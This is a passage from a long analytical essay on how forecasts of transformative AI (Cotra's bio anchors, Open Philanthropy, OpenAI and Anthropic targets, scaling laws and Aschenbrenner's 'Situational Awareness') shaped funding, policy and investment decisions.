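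Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as at least 10% by 2036 and called it "very contentious". A single estimate of "at least 10%" is almost impossible to prove wrong, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. But as of late 2026, halfway through the period, the number looks too low, if anything. Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, so two of the people behind the forecast have helped bring the forecasted technology closer.

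### From a probability to a priority

The organisation chose causes by how important they were, how much others neglected them, and whether money could achieve anything. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. He thought the stakes more than justified the work, despite only a 10% chance that it would matter within 20 years. He called this approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting that many grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes.

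He also said that if the forecast chance had been negligible, AI risk would still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority. The forecast weakened an objection he had once found persuasive, that today's safety research would be useless because AI would work quite differently by the time it became dangerous. At first he committed mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

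Karnofsky wrote that it was appropriate "to act as though" the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%. He only had to think the chance was large enough for a grant to be worth its cost, even if it was below 50%. Although his wording resembles Beckert's "as if", Beckert's theory fits this kind of decision less well, because the decision depends on a credible probability rather than a credible story about what will happen.

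A funder may even rank one grant above another because of a scenario it thinks unlikely. Suppose two grants each cost 1. Scholarships for students bring a benefit of 10 if transformative AI arrives after 2036, and nothing if it arrives earlier, because the students will not be ready. A crash programme for today's researchers brings 10 if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and nothing otherwise. At a 15% chance of early arrival, the scholarships have an expected benefit of 8.5 and the crash programme 1.5, so both are worth funding but the scholarships are better. Now suppose the crash programme would bring 60 instead of 10, because hardly anyone else is preparing for early arrival. Its expected benefit is then 9, which puts it ahead of the scholarships, although the funder still thinks early arrival unlikely. An outsider who saw only the grants could easily conclude that the funder expected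 transformative AI by 2036.

### The biological anchors method

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She posted the result, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), online for comment that September. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when someone could afford that much.

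Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra estimated the number from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" of the report's title.

| Anchor | Idea | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) |
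|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized model that can learn from tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium tasks | A brain-sized model that needs longer tasks to learn from | 3 × 10³⁴ |
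| Neural network, long tasks | A brain-sized model that needs tasks lasting up to years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Each anchor is a range of possible requirements around its median. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. She reduced the requirements slightly each year because researchers keep finding algorithms that achieve the same result with less computation. She also projected the largest training run anyone could afford in each year, based on the falling price of computation and the rising amount that companies would spend. The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted range that is affordable by then.

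A simplified version of Cotra's forecast shows why growth rates matter so much. It assumes a single requirement of 10³⁵ operations, a trillion times what GPT-3 took. Her assumptions imply that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years, which leads to 2042. Her actual median was later, about 2050, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive. She gave about a 10% chance by 2032 and 15% by 2036.

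In 2022 she moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. Her main reason was that AI might not have to automate all of science to be transformative, because if it automated AI research, the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. More recently, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost completely automated by 2026.

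### The objections and how they have aged

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI for decades, rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't think anyone could use brains or evolution to estimate how much computation a very different kind of machine would need, and he expected new techniques to make the calculation irrelevant. He also noted that forecasters have long placed AI about 30 years away. Alexander paraphrased him as predicting that someone will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world. One defence is that Cotra tried to show that her method would have given a date around 2050 in earlier years too, rather than a date that kept receding.

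A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended largely on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. He noted, almost as an aside, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges.

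Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with later data and projections. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of computation, and so foresaw the boom in data centres. But effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is an increase of about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year when she had assumed about 1.3-fold.

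Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The computation needed to match AlexNet's performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not directly optimise for something nobody had built. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

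With the higher rate, the simplified calculation above gives 2032 instead of 2042. Crox got 2030 when he put the new numbers into a more complex successor to Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. For comparison, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster there, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is an easier milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

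As of late 2026, Cotra's original median looks about twenty years too late. Nobody can yet judge its accuracy, because AI has not transformed the world economy, and her 2020 forecast allowed for an early arrival. But she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast. Yudkowsky was therefore right that her dates were too late, although according to Alexander this was not because of the new techniques Yudkowsky expected, which had not appeared. Nostalgebraist was wrong about which assumption mattered most but right that a couple of guesses determined the answer. Keepin had found the same weakness in the Austrian energy models, but he could do so only because he was an insider, whereas Cotra had published her assumptions for anyone to check.

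### What the report did inside the organisation

The report can't have caused Open Philanthropy to make AI a priority, because Karnofsky had done that four years earlier. Its 15% chance by 2036 was also close to his "at least 10%", so it gave the organisation no strong reason to change course. It could still have affected which projects got money.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claims that mistaken timelines and mistakenly low estimates of danger controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. He recalls its staff telling him that their views were represented by Cotra's report and by one from Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, and that his institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to follow from views like these. If he remembers correctly, this is a clear case of a credible forecast steering decisions despite being wrong.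 But he was an outsider, his institute wanted the money, and he asked readers to correct him.

Several commenters contradicted Yudkowsky's account. One, who seems to have known the organisation well, replied that most of its AI safety funding went to projects meant for shorter timelines and greater danger than Yudkowsky said it expected, and that many staff believed they could achieve more in those cases. The crash programme described above rests on the same reasoning. Another recalled in the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* discussion that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. A third said that its advisers had made unusually high returns by investing on the expectation of fast progress. If so, they committed themselves to a different forecast from the one their colleague Cotra published.

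A commenter's recollection suggests why the public and private forecasts might have differed. The commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people close to the organisation who took short timelines seriously but would not say so openly. They feared that others would conclude AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. This is a worry about performativity, and it may lead a forecaster to publish a blander forecast than the one she believes.

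All of this evidence comes from memory, and people may remember their timelines as shorter than they were because short timelines have turned out to be more accurate. The grants don't show what timelines people held either. Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI in 2017, but as one commenter pointed out, it could have done so because it expected AI late, because it expected AI soon, or for reasons unrelated to timelines.

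There is better evidence that the report made the debate more disciplined. Kokotajlo, commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines*, called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and wanted every discussion of timelines to start from it. He then changed the numbers he disagreed with and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied years later that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come first and the numbers afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think. A commenter on Alexander's 2026 review at Astral Codex Ten suspected that so many adjustable numbers left room for a socially acceptable answer. This is unproven, but people could plainly reach different dates with the model. To do so, they had to say which number they disagreed about,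 which is how Crox could find the one that was wrong.

The report also helped to legitimise the priority. In 2016 Karnofsky could cite only private conversations, but after 2020 he could cite a document of more than 200 pages. He made the public case in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, where three of the analyses he listed came from Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was its co-chief executive. However, Cotra had asked readers not to spread the report's graphs widely and had warned that its conclusions were not yet the organisation's "institutional view", so it would be unfair to treat the report as mere publicity.

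Donors could overrule any forecast. *An update from Good Ventures* announced that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would leave several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argues in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that from about 2023 Moskovitz's concern for his reputation narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. The hosts call the episode one-sided. If Habryka is right, some projects lost their chance of a grant regardless of anyone's AI timeline.

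### A grant for telling the story in Brussels

A much smaller funder gave a reason closer to Beckert's theory. Alexander also runs a grants programme for his blog's readers, which funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the original October announcement, includes $30,000 for Bengusu Ozcan of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, to raise awareness of AGI among EU policymakers. Alexander cited Americans' encouraging response to AI 2027, a detailed scenario published that April in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Ozcan's team was producing similar scenarios for Europe.

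He cited the scenario's reception and not its accuracy, which hardly anyone could have judged after six months. The American reception was useful evidence, because someone who pays for an awareness campaign needs to know whether such campaigns get attention. But a campaign can spread a mistaken forecast just as well as a correct one. Alexander was also a member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, so he had some stake in the idea that scenarios like it work.

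The think tank made a similar argument when it sought further money. *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, its page on the charitable funding website Manifund, describes a planned dashboard that would link the think tank's scenarios to figures such as unemployment and world economic output. The think tank wrote that the dashboard "provides credibility" and that meetings with officials provide reach. Unlike AI 2027, it offered five different futures, which makes officials less likely to rely entirely on a wrong one.

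Its final report, from July 2026, shows that about 98% of the money was spent on one analyst's salary over four months. The main product was CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options meant to work in all five futures. The team also briefed officials from the European Commission, national governments and international organisations, but did not name any decisions they had made as a result.

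## AI developers who forecast what they are building

The heads of AI companies have more say over when transformative AI arrives than Open Philanthropy, which could pay people to prepare for it but had little influence on its timing. If Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic names a year, he can move researchers and computers to meet it, much as EDF could sell electric heating to households that used less electricity than it had forecast. Such forecasts are partly plans, but they are also sales material, since both companies need investors to pay for the computers. Governments also listen to them, and the European Commission has relied on chief executives' statements for a claim of its own.

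### Two essays from 2024

Altman published "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words that is very confident in tone, on his website on 23 September 2024. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two to three thousand days from then is 2030 to 2032.

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October and described "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and that it might then produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

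*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text includes, leaves out and takes for granted. Barkett treats both essays as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that technology would make possible. Beckert's fictional expectations are a broader category, because people can also act on a future they dread.

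Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Each author distances himself from hype before making enormous claims. Amodei, for instance, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the end of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both present AGI as the next stage of history and hardly mention the decisions of particular firms; Altman reduces decades of research to "deep learning worked". Both admit risks without changing their conclusions. Neither discusses revenue, rivals or investors, although the future they describe would be hard to reach without companies like theirs.

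Two competitors have reasons to sound different, so Barkett attributes the similarity largely to the position they share. That may be right, but Barkett accepts that imitation and common market pressures could explain part of it, and two essays are too few to separate these causes. Barkett is also a little hard on Amodei. Barkett considers a hedge sincere if it narrows the claims that follow. Amodei discusses what would slow down even a very intelligent system, such as experiments that take time and data that nobody has collected. Barkett calls this a real analytical effort, yet concludes that it serves to make the optimism look calculated.

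The study examines rhetoric. Barkett says the method cannot show whether readers were persuaded, and sets aside whether the projections are accurate. The study does provide a good inventory of the things that Beckert says make a story credible, including a plot, some numbers and a speaker of high standing. To learn whether forecasts led anyone to commit money or change a policy, we need forecasts with dates.

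### Anthropic's date for Washington

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI action plan, Anthropic advised it to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay for the date. In the essay, published five months earlier, Amodei had only called 2026 possible, as the early end of a wide range. Anthropic was now giving that early date as its expectation to officials who might plan around it, though Amodei may have grown more confident in the meantime.

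Anthropic recommended tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of AI models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by 2027. The early date in its forecast made these measures look urgent. But an AI developer wants plentiful electricity whatever its timeline, and also benefits when foreign rivals can't buy the best chips. President Trump had already declared an energy emergency in January, two months before Anthropic sent its advice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes both the Biden and Trump administrations as enablers of the American AI industry. The order of events suggests that the forecast did little to create the government's enthusiasm for building.

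The period Anthropic named has not ended. AI has already produced groundbreaking results in mathematics, which was one of the bolder parts of the prediction. However, the prediction covers most disciplines, and Anthropic did not specify a test for whether it has come true. Even so, Anthropic's date already looks far better than the median of about 2050 in Cotra's 2020 report.

### An AI research intern by September 2026

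In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined him and clarified that this meant an AI that does research, not a person who studies AI. A reporter at The Information called this a "very specific prediction", although Altman had described both dates as "plausible", a qualification that is easily lost in headlines.

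The targets seem to have affected what OpenAI did. Altman called them the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, a secondhand account of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the company refocused its entire research operation around the goal. The intern was to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train and run AI.

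Here the same few people make the forecast and act on it, so they didn't have to persuade anyone else. It is less clear that the forecast caused the decision. The Information notes that an automated researcher had long been the "holy grail" of companies like OpenAI. The companies probably wanted one first and then set a date for building it, which would make the target closer to a normative scenario, such as the IEA's net-zero pathway, than to a prediction.

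In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on 29 September.

By its own assessment, OpenAI met its date. The account from six months earlier described a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries, whereas the intern OpenAI announced works under direction on tasks people have already defined. Doing a few days of a skilled researcher's work is a serious ability, and some human interns couldn't manage it. But OpenAI made the target easier to meet by publishing the definition along with the result.

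The wording of the second target has also changed. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *built for broad benefit* that it believed that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working alongside its staff. By September it was again talking about "an automated AI researcher". OpenAI could meet the June version and still fall well short of the September one, so anyone who wants to score this forecast in 2028 should decide now which version to use.

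### What the companies told investors

The October livestream also included a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. That spending would be hard to justify for a chatbot business alone, and the prospect of a machine that does research makes it easier to defend. Altman said in September 2026 that he had no timeline for taking OpenAI public, so the company still mostly has to convince private investors and lenders.

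OpenAI advised investors in its published terms to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play after AGI. This warning protects the company if the investment fails, but it also hints at how large the success might be. Anthropic used a more conventional argument in 2023. According to TechCrunch, the company predicted in a fundraising document that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. An investor who believed this had to invest right away or miss the opportunity. It is too early to judge the prediction, because it concerns the models that come after those years.

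Microsoft, which has put $13 billion into OpenAI, wanted or at least accepted a more concrete criterion than a story about the future. The AI Now Institute cites a report that the two companies' agreement defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. This is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it can be checked against financial accounts.

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, attributes Microsoft's investment in OpenAI to the belief that OpenAI might be building humanity's last invention. But he also points out that Microsoft put OpenAI's models into many of its own products. That would be a reason to invest even for a company with no view on AGI.

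### Budgeting a training run before making it

AI developers also make more mundane forecasts, which may matter more to how they spend their money. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across an enormous collection of writing and code. Developers measure how well it does this with the *loss*, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

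In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, one of them Amodei, published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation, more data and larger models. For computation, the simplest form of the law is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from small experiments. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89.

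Suppose a company makes three test runs that cost $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and measures losses of 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38. Each tenfold increase in spending has cut the loss by 11%. If the pattern continues, a $100 million run should reach about 1.89, and the company can make this estimate before paying for the run. At this rate, halving the loss with the same methods would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation, which is why the budgets get so large.

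Real text is partly unpredictable, so later versions of the scaling law add a constant below which the loss cannot fall. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using such a version to predict the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was accurate when OpenAI tested it on its own unpublished code.

A forecast like this hardly needs a persuasive speaker, because the people who pay for the training run learn within months whether it was accurate. If it wasn't, they will stop trusting the curve behind it, or at least stop paying for runs based on it. In Knight's terms, the company's position is closer to that of a fire insurer, who faces measurable risk, than to that of the banker who financed the first telegraph, who faced uncertainty that couldn't be measured.

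But nobody can sell loss, and a company can use a scaling law to work out fairly well that $100 million will buy a loss of 1.89 without knowing whether a model with that loss can write software or discover a drug. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark from November 2026 that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. To decide that the model is worth the price, the company still has to imagine what it will do.

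### The loss record that OpenAI published

Companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI released figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. The percentages below assume natural logarithms and are geometric means over all the tokens in the sample.

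| Model or level | Loss | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The table's rise from 40% to 47% seems small for the difference between GPT-4 and a system that does original mathematics, which suggests that the measure can make large advances look modest. Pachocki also wrote that AI could "conceivably" bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it had brought in mathematics.

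Two days later the evaluation group METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Ajeya Cotra had by then moved to METR from Open Philanthropy. The analysis plotted OpenAI's figures and fitted two straight lines to them, leaving the company's internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, since the formula gives a slightly smaller drop each year if computation keeps growing by the same factor. Something other than steady growth in computation must have changed.

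The forecast date depends almost entirely on which trend line one extends. Loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months at the recent rate, but would take around three years at the earlier rate.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that most of the jump came from OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model of that time in similar terms. If so, the steep line should flatten once the backlog is used up. The commenter doesn't insist that this explanation is true, only that METR should have treated it as the default. That seems fair. It is also hard to fit a trend to less than a year of models from one company.

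Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models meanwhile improved enormously, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no progress in those years.

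There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR hypothesised on 5 December that differences in how well models use the chance to write longer answers could hide the change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

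### Using the same number as a brake

Pachocki published the figures because he wanted developers to use loss as a shared limit. Each developer would promise not to train past a certain level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models better. OpenAI had already paused some of its training that year. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he thought they were worth publishing anyway.

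Anthropic reacted within two weeks. Kaplan (2026) released the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describing this as "responding in kind". Kaplan, who was lead author of the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he warned that if loss were used as a limit, developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, or use the waiting time to find better training methods.

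In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limiting perplexity but prefer other ways to slow AI development. They think companies could cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it look worse on the loss measure than it really was. They also list weaknesses that Pachocki had already conceded, such as the difficulty of comparing losses between companies and the unknown floor on loss.

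A company that controls the outcome it forecasts can treat the curve as a reason to buy more chips or as a reason to wait. The only visible effect of the disclosure so far is that a competitor disclosed its figures too, which didn't require either company to take the other's story on trust.

### Who benefits if AGI seems inevitable

The AI Now Institute argues that claims about imminent AGI are central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment". If AGI always seems close, it says, investors keep funding the data centres on which the largest companies depend. Officials also get an excuse to put off dealing with the harm that existing AI does, since the race appears to have its own momentum. The institute also criticises warnings of catastrophe, because they too make the technology seem all-powerful. It cites the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which spent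 a billion dollars on similar promises and failed by its own standards.

O'Sullivan calls the process the "manufacture of inevitability". He observes that experts have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. He thinks this timeframe is convenient because it is near enough to justify huge investment now but too far away for anyone to be held to account. Money and talent then go to the companies that make the promise, and other kinds of AI go without. The future narrows to match the prediction because the prediction "commanded resources", whether or not it was accurate. O'Sullivan's account is close to Beckert's, but he is much angrier about who profits.

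The argument about money is strong because it requires only that companies benefit when people believe them, not that they conspire. Some of the technical claims look weaker now. The AI Now Institute wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and cited a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers may still turn out to be right about AGI, but "shallow" is a poor description of a model that makes mathematical breakthroughs. O'Sullivan's receding horizon doesn't describe the latest forecasts well either, since OpenAI named a month less than a year ahead and announced a result when that month came.

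Some people who work at the companies seem to believe the forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts are not only a sales pitch. O'Sullivan himself describes the companies' safety teams as often staffed by believers in existential risk, and writes that OpenAI recruited employees with talk of saving humanity. Barkett also declines to treat the gap between Amodei's modest opening and his enormous claims as evidence of bad faith.

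Sincere belief would make deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. A company that recruits with talk of saving humanity will attract people who already expect AI to change the world. Many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, which makes it easier to believe forecasts that would make them rich. O'Sullivan points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour and employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He concludes that the episode was about profit, but staff who thought Altman was the right person to build AGI would have made the same threat. Employees know more than the public about what the next models can do, so their opinion deserves some weight on the next year or two. Beyond that they are guessing too, though they have more information than the public and a larger stake in the answer.

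## Two scenarios that reached investors: "Situational Awareness" and "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

Altman and Amodei can work towards the dates they name, but most investors can't make AI arrive sooner. They have to decide which scenario to believe, or which one other investors will believe. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a scenario he believed, and he ran a hedge fund that bet on it. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" and told readers it was not a prediction, but share prices fell the next day.

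### Counting in powers of ten

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI, he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He got the date by extending trends measured in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, so two orders of magnitude is a hundredfold increase. Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added, while growth factors have to be multiplied.

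He counted two kinds of growth this way. The computation used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together, they would increase effective computation about tenfold in one year and ten-thousandfold in four.

The third ingredient, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", is the hardest to express in powers of ten. Much of a model's ability goes unused if it can only reply to one message at a time, and it becomes far more useful if it can work through a problem in steps, use a computer and keep going for hours. He expected these changes to turn chatbots into agents that a company could employ much like remote workers.

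He used past progress to estimate what further orders of magnitude would mean for models' abilities. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training computation grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and better algorithms added another 1 or 2. He judged that this had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. By the end of 2027, he expected computation to add another 2 to 3 orders of magnitude and algorithms another 1 to 3. He argued that a second jump of the same size should take models from the level of a high-school student to that of an expert.

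The forecast increase totals between 3 and 6 orders of magnitude, compared with between 4.5 and 6 for the earlier jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At the low end, the increase by 2027 would be only about a thirtieth of the lowest estimate for the earlier one. Even if the count is exactly right, the next jump may not feel as big as the last. Scaling laws have the same limitation, because they predict a model's loss rather than its abilities.

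Even so, the argument is easy to follow and check, which must have helped it spread. Aschenbrenner wrote that it required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He added that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming, and that he was one of them. In Beckert's terms, he offered numbers and a story, and he had the standing of an insider.

### How the predictions look in late 2026

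| Claim in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computation grows about tenfold a year | Later estimates are very close to this | Right |
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Leading models do well on tests of professional office work and have produced original mathematics | Right |
| Companies spend on data centres on the way to a trillion-dollar cluster | Investment has run ahead of his projections | Right so far |
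| Models can do an AI researcher's or engineer's work by 2027 | OpenAI's "research intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction | Open |
| The US government has some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | It has none yet | Open |
| Openly released models fade as leading companies keep their methods secret | The best open models are some months behind | Wrong |
| Superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade | It has not arrived | Too early |

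This is a good record for such a bold prediction. Aschenbrenner's forecast of tenfold growth was almost exactly right, while Cotra's assumption had been far too low. But he wrote four years after her and could see much of the trend she had to guess.

His sketch of AI revenue, about $100 billion a year, looked too optimistic in the spring of 2026, when even generous estimates reached only about $60 billion. But in an investor letter that November, he put Anthropic's revenue alone at an annual rate of $81 billion in October, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

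The error about open models weakens his policy argument, much of which was that the United States should lock down its AI companies' secrets because whoever held them would have a decisive advantage. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy can delay access to the technology but not control it. His claim is defensible if read narrowly, since the very best models remain proprietary. A lead of a few months might also be decisive if progress became fast enough.

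### A fund built on the forecast

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter with the extrapolation, Aschenbrenner complained that "barely anyone is pricing all this in". If that was true, investors who did could make money. By the time Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised the essay that June, he had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI. So he had a financial interest in both the story and being right about it from the beginning.

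The first backers of Aschenbrenner's new firm included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He was in his early twenties and the firm had no returns yet, so they were relying on his argument and their judgment of him.

The portfolio closely matched the essay. Aschenbrenner had described a scramble for power contracts and transformers, and Fortune (2026) reported that his largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, alongside computing companies such as CoreWeave. The Free Press reported that he also bet against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, whose products he expected AI to make obsolete. The trades are consistent with a forecast steering a decision, but because Aschenbrenner was acting on his own forecast, they show that he was sincere and are only weak evidence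 that he could persuade others.

Outside investors also put money into the fund, but less than the headlines suggest. By March 2026, 93 investors had put about $1.8 billion into the main fund, while the firm reported $9.3 billion in assets. Most of the difference must have come from rising prices and borrowing. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reported gains of more than 1,000% since the launch. By then, the returns gave even investors who had never read the essay a good reason to join.

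In July 2026 the fund nearly collapsed. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it had grown to $45 billion and had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own. Traders began to worry that companies were spending enormous sums on AI infrastructure without clear returns, and shares in memory chip makers fell by about 30%. When the banks demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. The hedge fund Citadel bought most of his public portfolio at more than 10% below the market price, and he was left with about $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic.

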